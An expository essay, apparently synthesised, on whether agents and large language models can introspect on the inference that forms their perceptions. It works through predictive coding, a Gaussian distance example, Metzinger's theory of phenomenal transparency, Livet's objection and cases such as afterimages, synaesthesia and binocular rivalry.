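# Whether agents can introspect on the inference that forms their perceptions

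## What would count as observing one's own perceptual inference?

An agent would be introspecting on its perceptual inference if it observed the process that forms its perceptions, rather than just the resulting perceptions. The topic arises in philosophy of mind and cognitive science because many theories treat perception as inference. On these theories, a brain or machine receives only sensory data, and it estimates what is out there using a model of how such data arise. Someone who looks at a parked car sees a car a certain distance away, but does not seem to notice any estimating. It is an open question whether people could learn to notice it, or whether every agent that perceives this way must miss it. In the last few years, researchers have asked a similar question about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, whose internal processing experimenters can record and alter.

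### From unconscious inference to active inference

The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz gave the idea of perceptual inference its classic form in 1867, in a passage that Wiese and Metzinger (2017) quote in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*. Helmholtz held that the mental activities by which we judge that an object is in a certain place are generally unconscious. On his account, the senses supply only effects, from which we form an idea of the cause. He wrote that these activities are equivalent to a conclusion "in their result". They therefore resemble reasoning in what they produce, and nothing in the passage suggests that a perceiver could observe them as they happen.

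Perception needs something like inference because sensory data underdetermine their causes. A small car nearby and a large one further off can cast the same image on the retina, so no rule leads back from the image alone to the car. Wiese and Metzinger call this an inverse problem. The usual remedy is to bring in what the agent already expects, and the vocabulary for doing so comes from Bayesian statistics. A prior is the probability distribution over possible causes with which the agent starts. A likelihood gives the probability of the data under each possible cause. Together they make up a generative model, which has that name because one can run it forwards, from a supposed cause to mock sensory data. Bayes' rule runs it backwards:

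p(cause | data) = p(data | cause) × p(cause) / p(data)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over causes given the data. Perceptual inference is the exact or approximate computation of that posterior.

For realistic models the exact computation is often intractable, and predictive coding is one way to approximate it. The system predicts its sensory input from its current estimate, compares the prediction with the actual input, and revises the estimate to reduce the difference, called the prediction error. *'Seeing the Dark'* (Limanowski and Friston, 2018) describes the hierarchical version, in which higher levels of the model represent more abstract states of the world over longer stretches of time. They send predictions to lower levels, which send prediction errors back up. The system weights each error by its precision, the inverse of its variance, so more precise errors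 change the estimate more. It also has to estimate these precisions, a process Limanowski and Friston equate with attention.

Active inference extends the scheme to action. An agent can reduce prediction error by changing its estimate or by changing its input, for instance by walking up to the car. On this theory, perception and action both minimise variational free energy, which is an upper bound on how improbable the agent's data are under its model.

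All of this describes a computation, and how literally it applies to brains is disputed. Wiese and Metzinger point to Alex Kiefer, who holds that brains literally engage in inference, and to Jelle Bruineberg, who doubts it. The dispute matters here because if a brain only behaves as though it combined priors with data, it contains no inference for its owner to observe, and anyone who reported one would be mistaken, even if the theory summarised behaviour well.

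### Two inferences with one result

Suppose an agent judges how far away a parked car is at dusk. Before looking, it expects the car at 10 metres, with a variance of 4. Its eyes then deliver a measurement of 16 metres, with a variance of 2. When the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), the precisions add, and the posterior mean is the average of the two means weighted by their precisions:

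posterior precision = 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75

posterior mean = (0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 16) / 0.75 = 14

Another agent expects the car at 12 metres with a variance of 2, and its visual estimate is 18 metres with a variance of 4. The precisions are now reversed, with 0.5 for the expectation and 0.25 for the visual estimate. Their sum is still 0.75, and the mean is (0.5 × 12 + 0.25 × 18) / 0.75, which is again 14.

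| | First inference | Second inference |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean and variance | 10 and 4 | 12 and 2 |
| Measurement and variance | 16 and 2 | 18 and 4 |
| Prediction error | 6 | 6 |
| Share of the error that the estimate absorbs | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Posterior mean and precision | 14 and 0.75 | 14 and 0.75 |

The first agent relied mostly on its measurement and the second mostly on its prior, but an agent that keeps only the posterior cannot tell which of the two it did. Infinitely many combinations of prior and measurement yield this same posterior, because it depends only on the sum of their precisions (here 0.75) and the sum of their means multiplied by their precisions (here 10.5).

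Keeping more than the posterior helps only if the agent keeps a record of how it weighted its prior and its measurement, because that weighting distinguishes the two cases. The raw prediction error is 6 metres in both. The measurement is also equally improbable, since each agent's prediction of its own measurement has a variance of 4 + 2 = 6 and misses by 6 metres. An agent that stored its percept, prediction error and minimised free energy therefore still could not tell where the percept came from.

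An agent whose model is right has little reason to know how it reached its posterior, because the posterior contains everything it needs to combine this estimate with the next independent measurement. This history matters when something in the model is wrong. If the agent learns that its eyes were giving worthless readings, it should fall back to 10 metres in the first inference and 12 in the second, but it can't tell which from the posterior alone. So a perceptual system could work well for a long time while discarding the information it would need to introspect on its inferences.

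### Four grades of access

"Access to one's own inference" can mean several things, and the example separates them.

1. Content: what the percept represents. Here, a car about 14 metres away.
2. Reliability: how much trust the estimate deserves. Here, a precision of 0.75, or a standard deviation of about 1.15 metres.
3. Parameters: the settings of the generative model that went into the estimate. In the first inference these are a prior mean of 10, a prior variance of 4 and a sensory variance of 2.
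4. Steps: the operations that led from prior and data to posterior.

Access to one grade does not give access to the next. An estimate of 14 metres is compatible with any precision, and a posterior with mean 14 and precision 0.75 is compatible with both sets of parameters in the table. Two systems with the same parameters can also reach the same result by different steps. One might compute the weighted average in a single operation. Another might start from the prior mean and repeatedly correct its estimate, each time adding half of the remaining distance to the measurement and subtracting a quarter of the distance already travelled from the prior mean. In the first inference, its estimate would run 10, 13, 13.75, 13.94, approaching 14.

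The usual view in psychology is that people can achieve the first grade but not the last. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) cite the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who wrote that the processes which construct percepts "never appear in consciousness, their products do". They add that it would be absurd to ask people how much they relied on converging parallel lines when judging depth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), philosophers also generally hold that early visual processing is not open to introspection. But the contrast between product and process is too coarse for the middle grades. The precision of a posterior is arguably part of the product. A prior is a standing setting that the process uses, which makes it neither product nor process.

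Nisbett and Wilson also describe a mistake that is relevant to the fourth grade. An acquaintance, asked how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name, replied that he knew exactly how: he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They object that this answer gives only an intermediate result and leaves unexplained how he recalled his uncle's surname. The same objection would apply in part to an agent that reported the sequence 10, 13, 13.75. Its list would distinguish gradual correction from a one-step average, which is information about the computation. But to report the operation itself, the agent would also have to correctly identify what moved the estimate from 13 to 13.75, and its report would have to differ if another rule had moved it.

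The grade an agent could reach depends partly on how its parts connect. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023) starts from the premise that a system can report its own inferences only if some of its parts take the output of other parts as input.

 

That paper calls this self-access. If the reporting part receives only the posterior, the agent can reach the grades of content and reliability at best. To reach the higher grades, the reporting part must also receive the weights or a record of the operations.

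### Knowing about a process without observing it

Most of the ways people learn about their own minds are not introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three minimal conditions for introspection: the process must aim at knowledge of mental states, only one's own, and only current or very recent ones. Many philosophers add that the knowledge must be fairly direct and that the process must detect a state that already exists, so a thought that creates the state it describes does not qualify. Seeing in a mirror that one is angry is not introspection, and neither is reading about one's own brain activity off a scanner.

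Knowing the theory of perceptual inference is what is most easily mistaken for observing one's own. An agent that has read a statistics textbook can correctly state that it weighted its expectations by their precision without having observed itself do so. Limanowski and Friston make this point when discussing phenomenal transparency. An experience is transparent when its content is present to the subject but the process that constructs it is not. Someone may come to believe that an inner process constructs a percept without gaining any more access to that process.

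An experiment on social judgment, rather than perception, by Nisbett and Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson report, shows that reports based on theory can look like introspection. Participants read a job applicant's file, rated her, and then stated how much each of five factors, such as her having spilled coffee in the interview, had influenced their ratings. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed the influences from a bare summary. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98, so the participants' accuracy need not reflect self-knowledge. For ratings of liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common theories about what influences such judgments,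 and that these theories happened to be right about intelligence.

An agent can also infer its parameters from its own behaviour. Suppose the agent at dusk estimates the distances of many cars, with the same prior each time, and then checks them with a tape measure. Its average estimate will be 3.3 metres plus two thirds of the true distance if it has the parameters of the first inference, and 8 metres plus one third of the true distance if it has those of the second. The slope is the weight the agent gives its eyes, and the agent can calculate its prior mean from the slope and intercept together. This is knowledge of the third grade. It is correct and takes work to acquire, and a psychologist with the same figures would arrive at it in the same way.

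### What a genuine case would need

A report counts as an observation of an inference only if it is accurate, is caused by the process it describes, and could not be produced from outside evidence alone.

An agent's reports can count as observations of its own perceptual inference without being perfectly accurate, just as we can see things even though our eyesight is sometimes wrong. Judging the accuracy of such reports requires an independent measure of what they describe, which is harder to get for a brain's priors than for the settings of a simulated agent.

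The causal condition rules out reports that are true by luck or training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this condition grounding, which means that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. A language model that describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for such models, may be right only because it learned the phrase in training. An experimenter could test for grounding in perception by switching an agent from the first inference in the table to the second, while the posterior stays at 14 metres with precision 0.75. A grounded report of the prior has to change from 10 to 12, while a report that depends only on the percept cannot change, because the percept stays the same.

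The condition about outside evidence is the hardest to state. Philosophers speak of privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates with hunger. A person knows she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while everyone else must rely on her face, her words or physiological measurements. The condition would be too strong if it ruled out any outside access, since a scientist with good enough instruments might be able to measure any internal quantity. By Nisbett and Wilson's weaker standard, a report shows awareness if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who know the stimulus and the response in general terms.

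In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection in an AI system as gaining information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. They were replying to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who had required only an accurate description with a causal link to the state. Their counterexample is a sleeper whose temperature an experimenter takes. On waking, the subject looks at the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but nobody would call it introspection. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the agent with the tape measure, whose parameters caused the pattern in its estimates. Lindsey guards against a related shortcut by requiring that the causal path from state to report stay internal, without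 passing through the system's earlier outputs.

For perception, this condition matters most at the lower grades, where it is easy to succeed without introspecting. A person can report the content of her percept by looking at the car and describing it, without attending to her mind. She can report low confidence by inferring it from the dusk, as any bystander could. The switching test should therefore compare the agent with an observer who has the same view of the scene and a list of the agent's past answers. If the observer names the prior as often as the agent does, the agent's success is no evidence of introspection.

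*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that even privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. Every computation in a language model uses its hidden states, the internal activity between input and output, so a report can depend on them without being about them. Sentiment analysis, for example, reads hidden states, but nobody considers it introspection. The paper imagines a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal quantity passes a threshold. The perceptual counterpart would be a rule that prints "I relied on my expectations" whenever the estimate moves by less than half of the prediction error. It would print this for the second inference but not the first. The report would be accurate and caused by the weighting, and an outside observer could not easily match it.

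Whether such a rule observes anything depends on how strictly observation is defined. Singh and colleagues require the system to represent its first-order state as its own, and they think that showing this will take evidence about internal organisation as well as correct answers. Philosophers who model introspection on a simple self-scanning mechanism could accept a weaker requirement. The three conditions establish that information about an inference reaches an agent's reports by a private route, but not that the agent performs second-order inference, in which it estimates the state or reliability of the first inference and that estimate could itself be wrong.

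## Why do perceptions not seem like representations?

People who try to observe their own perceiving usually find only the things they perceive. Someone looking at the parked car can shift her attention from its distance to its colour or its outline, but each of these seems to be a property of the car rather than an estimate. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, because it resembles looking through a clean window. If transparency is unavoidable, nobody can observe perceptual inference, but if it results from a limit on attention, there might be exceptions.

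### Looking for an experience and finding blue

*Dretske on transparency* (Metzinger, 2019) quotes the passages from 1903 in which the English philosopher G. E. Moore gave the classic description of transparency. Moore compared a sensation of blue with a sensation of green. They differ in colour but share something he called consciousness. He found the blue easy to pick out, but when he tried to focus on the consciousness, it seemed to vanish, as though he were looking through it at the colour.

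In 1990, Gilbert Harman asked readers to look at a tree and attend to features of their visual experience. He predicted that they would find only features of the tree, including its relations to their viewpoint. Someone looking at a painting can attend to the brushstrokes as well as the scene, but Harman held that nobody can attend to the "mental paint" that makes an experience an experience of a tree.

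In 1995, Fred Dretske proposed as an explanation that people learn about their experiences by what he called displaced perception, which means finding out about one thing by perceiving another. A driver learns that the tank is empty by looking at the fuel gauge. In the same way, a woman who sees a blue shirt can know that she is having an experience of blue. Her senses represent the shirt, and she then applies the concept of an experience of blue. She doesn't need to perceive the experience itself, and she can be right about it even if the shirt is really white.

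If all introspection worked like this, it could hardly reveal perceptual inference. The agent at dusk would have to learn about its inference from what its percept represents, a car about 14 metres away, and either of the two priors can lead to a percept with that content. But Andreas Kemmerling pointed out a weakness in Dretske's account in 1999. A representation of the shirt's colour has to change with that colour, whereas a representation of how someone sees the shirt has to change with her percept, even when the percept is wrong. A single state cannot do both, because her percept can change while the shirt's colour stays the same. Knowing one's percepts therefore seems to require some mechanism besides perception of the world, and that mechanism might also carry information about how the percepts arose.

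Right after comparing consciousness to something diaphanous, Moore added that people can notice it if they look closely and "know that there is something to look for". Metzinger argues that many later philosophers misread Moore, whose stated aim was to make his readers see the element that usually escapes them. But Moore thought people could notice their awareness of blue, which is less than noticing how their visual system arrived at blue. He also knew of no philosopher who could hold the awareness and the blue in mind and compare them, as anyone can compare blue with green.

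### Hidden vehicles and hidden stages

Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, summarizes an argument from his book *Being No One* that transparency results from the way the brain processes information. He starts from the definition that was standard by then, on which an experience is transparent when introspection reaches its content but not its vehicle. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, explains for readers outside philosophy that the vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, and the content is what that state means. Someone holding a sheet of paper is aware of the paper but not of the brain process that represents it, which is not paper-like.

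Metzinger finds this definition unsatisfactory, especially because philosophers tend to assume it fits every conscious state. But people experience some of their states, such as deliberate thoughts, as representations that might be false. He therefore instead defines a conscious representation as transparent if the system cannot attend to the earlier stages of the processing that produced it. The more of those stages the system can attend to, the more opaque the representation is, and the better the system can recognise it as something it has constructed.

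The two definitions give different results for the agent that corrects its distance estimate step by step, from 10 metres to 13 and then 13.75. Suppose it could attend to the estimate of 13 metres. Because that estimate is an earlier stage, the percept would be partly opaque on Metzinger's definition. But the estimate also has its own content, a car 13 metres away, so the agent would still be attending only to contents and its percept would count as transparent on the standard definition.

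For perceptual inference, it is also more useful to ask about stages than about vehicles. Güven Güzeldere, whom Metzinger quotes, warned in 1995 that even unlimited information about a brain state's intrinsic properties may not reveal what the state represents, because its content depends on its relations to other things. An agent that could feel its neurons firing would be observing vehicles. Feeling them fire would not tell it that one pattern was a prior about distance and another a measurement, and it would need to know this to observe an inference.

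In 2005, Metzinger used hidden stages to define transparency. In 2019, he returned to defining it by content, now restricted to some conscious states, and used hidden stages to explain why those states are transparent. The 2019 explanation could turn out to be false, but under the 2005 definition no experiment could find a transparent state whose earlier stages attention can reach, because such a state would not count as transparent.

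### Why transparency comes in degrees

According to Metzinger, the degree of transparency is "inversely proportional" to how far earlier processing stages are available to introspective attention. He must mean only that transparency falls as availability rises, because strict inverse proportion would make transparency infinite at zero availability, which is where he locates full transparency. He gives no unit for either quantity.

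A process usually has many stages, and attention may reach only some of them, so transparency is a matter of degree. Seeing is near the transparent end. Deliberate reasoning is near the opaque end, since someone doing mental arithmetic can attend to the steps as she performs them and is aware that the answer may be wrong. Emotions vary, and the same emotion can shift between transparent and opaque. Metzinger describes someone who simply knows that a partner is cheating, then begins to suspect that the feeling comes from old injuries. What seemed to be a fact about the partner now seems to be an event in the jealous person's own mind, and it may switch back and forth several times.

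Metzinger also suggests why attention can follow reasoning better than seeing. Attention has limited temporal resolution, and some representational processes are too fast for it. If the estimate of the car's distance settles before attention can select any intermediate value, only the final value lasts long enough for the agent to attend to it. A chain of thought unfolds slowly enough for the thinker to notice it as a process. Metzinger finds a forerunner of this idea in the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote that the sensation of touching something hard passes through the mind instantaneously and serves only to introduce the hardness, so people never attend to the sensation itself.

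In a related proposal, the psychologist Ernst Pöppel suggested that oscillations in the brain divide processing into short units. On Metzinger's interpretation, the brain does not represent any order among events within a unit, and so deletes information about its own processing. An agent built like this could not experience one estimate as coming before another in the same unit, even if both left some trace in its experience. The estimates of 10, 13 and 13.75 metres would therefore not appear to it as steps.

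However, speed cannot be the whole explanation. If an agent stored the weights it gave to its prior and its measurement, it could attend to them afterwards, even if the process was fast. And a person cannot observe her expectations about the size of cars forming, even though this may take years. To attend to a process, an agent needs access to information about it as well as enough time.

### A blind spot for attention

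Metzinger calls the resulting limitation autoepistemic closure, a structural deficit in a system's ability to gain knowledge about itself. He limits this closure to attention and says it does not prevent theoretical knowledge, although in one passage he says more broadly that people in ordinary waking states cannot realise that the content of their experience is partly their own construction. He distinguishes it from Colin McGinn's "cognitive closure", the idea that some problems lie beyond the reach of human concepts. He also says that the opaque parts of the human self-model, such as those involved in reasoning, violate autoepistemic closure. People can therefore question whether things are as they appear, even though their visual percepts remain transparent.

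This explains why, as Limanowski and Friston note, believing in an inner process gives no access to it. The belief is a further representation, and acquiring it does not make the earlier stages of vision available to attention. This also fits Moore's remark that knowing what to look for would help, but that only someone who also looked attentively enough would notice anything.

Phantom limbs show that such knowledge can have little effect on experience. The neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran worked with patients who still felt a lost arm, which in some cases seemed paralysed. As Metzinger recounts, a patient put his healthy arm into a box on one side of an upright mirror and imagined the phantom on the other side. He then saw what looked like two hands, and Ramachandran asked him to move both. Ramachandran used mirrors of this kind to produce illusions of movement in phantom limbs.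 The patients had these illusions even though they knew that the arm was gone and presumably knew that they were looking at a reflection.

Conversely, a percept can seem direct without being direct. Metzinger blames many bad arguments in philosophy on the assumption that what seems direct is direct, and he notes that an unrecognised hallucination can seem just as direct as accurate perception. The same applies to intuitions. People who have one feel that they just know something, but Metzinger observes in *Splendor and misery of self-models* that they have no introspective access to how they came to know it. An agent that cannot attend to the earlier stages of its processing would find no inference when it introspected, even if inference had produced its percepts. Its failure to find any is therefore poor evidence against the theory that perception is inference.

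Metzinger thinks that transparency benefits the organism. It reduces computational load, because the mechanisms that use a percept do not have to process information about how the brain produced it, and it keeps the organism from getting lost in exploring its own workings. It also allows the organism to treat information as fact. An animal that experiences an approaching car simply as a car can get out of its way without first considering whether the percept is accurate. The animal only has to behave as though the world it represents is there, which does not require beliefs or language. Some opacity is also useful, because an organism that can represent a percept as possibly false can distinguish appearance from reality.

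Transparency saves only the computation needed to make the earlier stages of processing available to attention, memory and speech, because the brain still has to carry out those stages. The brain also loses a record of them that it would need if its model were wrong. Even a large benefit would explain only why evolution might have preserved transparency, not how hidden processing makes a percept seem real.

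### Four kinds of introspection

Metzinger's definition depends on what introspective attention is. He distinguishes four kinds of introspection by whether the mind attends to its own states or thinks about them, and by whether those states belong to the part of its overall model that represents the outside world (the world-model) or the part that represents the system itself (the self-model). Attention gives more processing resources to part of a representation without forming a concept of it, while thought forms or applies a concept.

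| | Directed at the world-model | Directed at the self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Looking closely at a car | Feeling one's hunger, or watching thoughts come and go in meditation |
| Thought | Recognising the object as a car | Thinking about oneself as oneself, as in "I am hungry" |

Metzinger calls looking at a car introspection because the representation of the car is inside the brain, so attending to it is attending to an internal state, even though that state represents something external. He concedes that the two kinds of introspection directed at the world-model are introspection only in a rather trivial sense, and people do not experience them as looking inward.

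Looking harder at the car is attention to the world-model, and it yields more detail about the car. Thinking "my brain is combining a prior with a measurement" is thought about the self-model, and anyone who knows the theory can do it. Observing the inference would require attention to a part of the self-model that represents the perceptual process. Metzinger describes all four kinds in the table as operating on a model that already exists, so even an agent with excellent attention could not find the inference there unless its brain had already represented it.

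Philosophers disagree about whether attention to experience is a distinct process. Some hold that people can attend directly to properties of their experience, but *Introspective Attention* asks whether these philosophers can say more about what this form of attention is. If it is just perceptual attention, it may select only the objects that a percept represents, as Harman predicted for the tree. Metzinger's examples of attention to the self-model make this less likely. Someone who suddenly notices that her mind has wandered, for instance, has attended to a mental process. But that process is slow and concerns thought, so the example does not show that she could also attend to a visual process.

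Metzinger also applies transparency to the self-model, which represents the whole organism, including its body, emotions and thinking. Usually the organism cannot recognise much of this as a model, especially the part that represents its body. According to Metzinger, it therefore experiences itself as a self it is in direct contact with. He concludes that no selves exist in the world, only organisms with such self-models. He also thinks that a transparent self-model keeps the organism from endlessly modelling itself modelling itself.

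Metzinger's conclusion about selves is more controversial than his account of perception and does not follow from it. A transparent representation can be accurate, so the self-model may represent something real even if it is transparent. The idea of a transparent self-model is still useful for understanding what people notice when they perceive. Metzinger points out that conscious experience often represents the relation between the self and an object, as in "I am someone who is currently visually attending to the colour of the book". People are therefore aware that they are seeing, which may be close to what Moore wanted his readers to notice. But they experience this as a relation between a self and a book that both simply seem to be there, and they don't experience the processing that produced the representations of either.

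### Other meanings of "transparent"

The word "transparent" has so many uses that Bordini (2022), in *Seeing through Transparency*, calls the idea of transparent experience "quite fuzzy". Metzinger's notion of transparency concerns how conscious experience seems to its subject, and he distinguishes it from three others.

Epistemic transparency is the doctrine, associated with Descartes, that people cannot be wrong about what is in their own consciousness. Metzinger thinks it is refuted by, among other things, Anton-Babinski syndrome, in which patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. He thinks phenomenal transparency makes the doctrine tempting, because when introspection itself seems direct, people cannot easily imagine how it could go wrong.

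Referential transparency is a property of the contexts in which words occur. If Mark Twain wrote a novel, then Samuel Clemens wrote a novel, because the two names refer to the same man. But someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote a novel without believing that Samuel Clemens did. The first context is referentially transparent and the second is opaque. Animals without language have no sentences that could be referentially transparent or opaque, but their percepts could still be phenomenally transparent.

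In communication theory, a channel is transparent if it delivers a message unchanged, however it processes the message on the way. An e-mail system may encode a message and split it into pieces, but the recipient sees only what the sender wrote. Perception also hides its intermediate processing, but perceptual inference has no finished message to reproduce. It has to work out the cause from data that fit more than one possible cause.

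Researchers in explainable AI use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense to Metzinger's. They call a system transparent when people can inspect how it reaches its outputs, whereas a percept is phenomenally transparent when its subject cannot inspect how it arose. A system could be transparent to its engineers while its own reports drew only on its final outputs. Its representations would still not be phenomenally transparent unless they were conscious, because Metzinger defines unconscious representations as neither transparent nor opaque.

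### Livet's objection

The philosopher Pierre Livet suspected that Metzinger had conflated several notions under phenomenal transparency. In *What is transparency?*, Livet (2005) accepts that every conscious experience has a transparent core, in which the subject is directed at something, assumes that it exists, and is insensitive to some unconscious processing. But he denies that being sensitive to earlier stages of processing means experiencing a percept as the product of one's own modelling. People may instead notice a gap or an incoherence in what they perceive, sense something odd about it, or search for something they cannot yet make out.

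An agent can be sensitive to unfinished processing and still take its percept to show it the world. Suppose an agent sees a dark shape at dusk and cannot tell whether it is a car or a hedge. The agent is sensitive to its perception not having settled, but it wonders what the thing over there is, and need not think of the shape as a representation. Livet adds that people often leave such a conflict unresolved while they go on perceiving. If the conflict becomes serious, they revise their assumption about the thing, and to do that they have to keep assuming that the conflict concerns something that exists.

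This objection threatens the principle that opacity rises with the availability of earlier stages. In Livet's cases, the perceiver experiences some sign of those stages, but the percept does not come to seem like a construct. "Opacity" also has a weaker sense that does not require access to earlier stages. *Quadt's proposal for an alternative metaphysical framework*, a commentary on Lisa Quadt's work, illustrates Metzinger's distinction with an apple. The perception is transparent if the perceiver is conscious only of the apple, and opaque if she is also aware of her mental state of seeing it. She could be aware that she is seeing an apple without knowing how her visual system identified it.

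In *Reply to Livet*, Metzinger (2006) objects to Livet's statement that transparency involves an implication that the represented things exist. He says Livet has confused phenomenal transparency with referential transparency, a property of certain sentences, which imply the existence of what they mention. He is right about the terms, but Livet's substantive point still holds. Metzinger himself wrote in a 2005 summary that a transparent world-model makes a system behave on the implicit assumption that a world is present. In 2019 he wrote that people perceive transparent objects as existing, and suggested that this may even make it possible for language to refer to things. Livet's "assumption of existence" can mean this way of perceiving and behaving, without any claim about sentences.

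Pointing out the confusion also doesn't answer the cases of gaps and searching. Metzinger's defenders could say that transparency comes in degrees, so a shape that has not settled is slightly opaque. But that would save the principle only by treating opacity as some access to unsettled processing. Opacity would then no longer imply that the agent experiences its percept as a representation, which is what the principle was supposed to explain. It seems better to treat access to processing and seeming like a representation as two variables and ask how closely they are related.

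### A definition that seems circular

Metzinger himself raises another difficulty. His 2005 account lists three conditions for the simplest form of consciousness: information must be available throughout the system, appear as present now, and be transparent. But he also says that only representations that already meet the minimal conditions for consciousness can be transparent, so transparency and consciousness would each require the other.

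He replies that the choice of conditions depends on what one wants to explain. A theory of ordinary experience, which belongs to a self with a point of view, has to include a self-model that is at least partly transparent. A theory that is also meant to cover states without a self, such as some that people report from spiritual practice or severe depersonalisation, may not need transparency as a condition for consciousness. By 2019 he said without qualification that transparency is not necessary for conscious experience.

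This breaks the circle, but only because transparency no longer helps to explain what makes a representation conscious. This matters little for perceptual inference, because one can assume that people consciously see the car and ask why it does not seem to them to be a representation. Hidden stages may still explain that.

### Do hidden stages make a percept seem real?

If attention cannot reach the earlier stages of processing, the perceiver will not experience the car as their outcome. The car might still not seem real, since a percept could in principle seem neither real nor constructed. Metzinger's explanation therefore also requires that a mind treat whatever it represents as fact unless something marks it as a representation, though he often writes as if naive realism followed by conceptual necessity. His comparison with a window makes this default plausible. Someone who looks at a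 bird through clean glass does not see the glass, and nothing she sees indicates that she is missing it. But whether brains have such a default is an empirical question.

Synaesthesia is a difficult case for the explanation. People with synaesthesia experience an additional sensation when they perceive something, such as a colour whenever they see a certain letter. Metzinger notes that these sensations can be vivid without feeling real, and he classes them as opaque. But it is far from obvious that they can attend to the stages by which the letter produced the colour. If the colour simply appears to them, then the stages are hidden and the colour still does not seem real, so hidden stages would not be enough to make a percept seem real.

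The neuroscientist Anil Seth has proposed a different explanation, which Metzinger discusses. On Seth's view, the brain's generative model also represents how sensory input would change if the perceiver acted, even when she does not act. Her model of a parked car covers what she would see if she walked round it or crouched down. Seth holds that the great number of such possibilities in the model gives the car its felt presence. The colour a synaesthete sees with a letter has no comparable structure for the brain to learn, so the model of it contains few such possibilities and the colour does not seem real. Metzinger mentions two doubts. Seth may be explaining why something seems to be an object rather than why it seems real. And the feeling of reality may instead depend on how many levels the generative model has, since deep models represent objects as causes that stay the same while the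 input changes.

Hidden stages could also accompany felt reality without causing it. Metzinger suggests that the sense of uncertainty in opaque perception may correlate with unconscious prediction error. If so, when the brain fails to find an estimate that fits its data, the percept may seem unreal because the error remains large, and some of the processing may become available to attention because it goes on for longer. Neither effect would occur when the brain settles on an estimate quickly. Availability and opacity would then rise and fall together, as Metzinger's principle says, although neither caused the other.

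To decide between these explanations, experiments would need to change one factor at a time. If Seth is right, an object in a virtual scene should seem less real once observers learn that its image never responds to their movements, even if they gain no access to their own processing. If Metzinger is right, an object should seem less real when observers can attend to more of the processing that forms their perception of it, even if the object behaves as before and prediction error does not increase. Experimenters might give observers that access by slowing the formation of a percept until attention can follow it.

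## When does a perception seem constructed?

Some perceptions seem unreal even outside experiments. An afterimage does not look like part of the wall behind it, and dreamers sometimes realise that they are dreaming. Metzinger classes such states as phenomenally opaque, which makes them a natural place to look for evidence that people notice their own perceptual inference. But a person can notice that something is unreal without noticing how her mind produced it, and this seems to be what happens in most known cases.

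### Afterimages, synaesthetic colours and hallucinations

Metzinger says that people typically experience opaque perceptions as obvious misrepresentations, and think that something must be wrong with their eyes or that they must have taken a drug by accident. His visual examples include afterimages, synaesthetic colours, illusions that look wrong while they last, images on the edge of sleep, and hallucinated patterns such as lattices, tunnels and spirals. Someone who realises that she is misperceiving something may still not know how the perception was formed, just as a driver who discovers that her fuel gauge is wrong has not learned how the gauge works.

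"Real" is also ambiguous. In *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies*, Seth distinguishes three properties. What someone perceives has subjective veridicality, or perceptual presence, if she experiences it as part of the real world. It has doxastic veridicality if, after thinking about it, she believes it reflects the real world, and objective veridicality if it actually does, at least in part. Metzinger's opacity concerns the first property, although people's reports often concern the second.

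Seth has a fairly good explanation of why afterimages lack presence. He suggests that they seem unreal because they violate the brain's predictions about how a cause in the world would behave when the eyes move. Suppose someone looks at a bright lamp and then sees a coloured patch on a white wall. If the patch were a stain, its image would slide 10 degrees across her retina whenever she turned her eyes by 10 degrees. The image does not slide, so the patch seems to travel with her gaze.

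She correctly notices, then, that the patch depends on her. But this only answers an ordinary perceptual question about what is causing the input, which in this case is her own visual system. She learns nothing about how her brain weighed one possible cause against the other.

A synaesthete who sees red whenever she reads the letter A also sees that the ink is black. Seth stresses that the added sensation never replaces the one that triggers it, comes automatically and stays the same over the years. She can therefore notice that the colour is not in the ink and that the letter brings it on. But she learns only what triggers the colour, and researchers disagree about how the letter produces it. Some attribute synaesthesia to increased cross-activation at early stages of processing, while others attribute it to feedback from higher levels. If synaesthetes could observe how letters produce their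 colours, their reports would presumably have helped to settle the disagreement.

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost part of their sight and see things that are not there. Metzinger classes their hallucinations as opaque, but Seth cites them as content that can seem real even though the patient knows it is not. They may both be right, about different patients. A patient who says "I know it isn't real" could fit either account. If she sees a stranger in her kitchen, she may say this because the stranger looks unreal, or because he looks real but her doctor has explained the condition. In the second case only her belief has changed, and the percept is as transparent as any other. The term "pseudo-hallucination", for a hallucination that the person recognises as one, covers both cases.

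The geometric patterns are more suggestive, because their shapes may depend on how the visual system is wired. If so, someone who sees a spiral sees an effect of her own processing. But she doesn't see the wiring itself, and she would need a theory of the visual cortex to infer it from the spiral.

### When a figure switches

A Necker cube is a line drawing of a wire-frame cube. People see it from above for a while and then, suddenly, from below. The two views seem equally real. But the viewer can see that the lines have not moved, so she can conclude that the change took place in her.

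A related effect, binocular rivalry, occurs when experimenters show a face to one eye and a house to the other. People mostly see the two in turn. Wiese's *Perceptual Presence in the Kuhnian-Popperian Bayesian Brain* describes an explanation by Jakob Hohwy, Andreas Roepstorff and Karl Friston, in which the brain has two competing models, one for each image. Each model can explain only part of the input, so whichever one the brain adopts leaves a large prediction error. That model's prior probability falls over time, until the brain revises its estimate and the other image appears. During the change, people sometimes see a patchwork of the house and the face.

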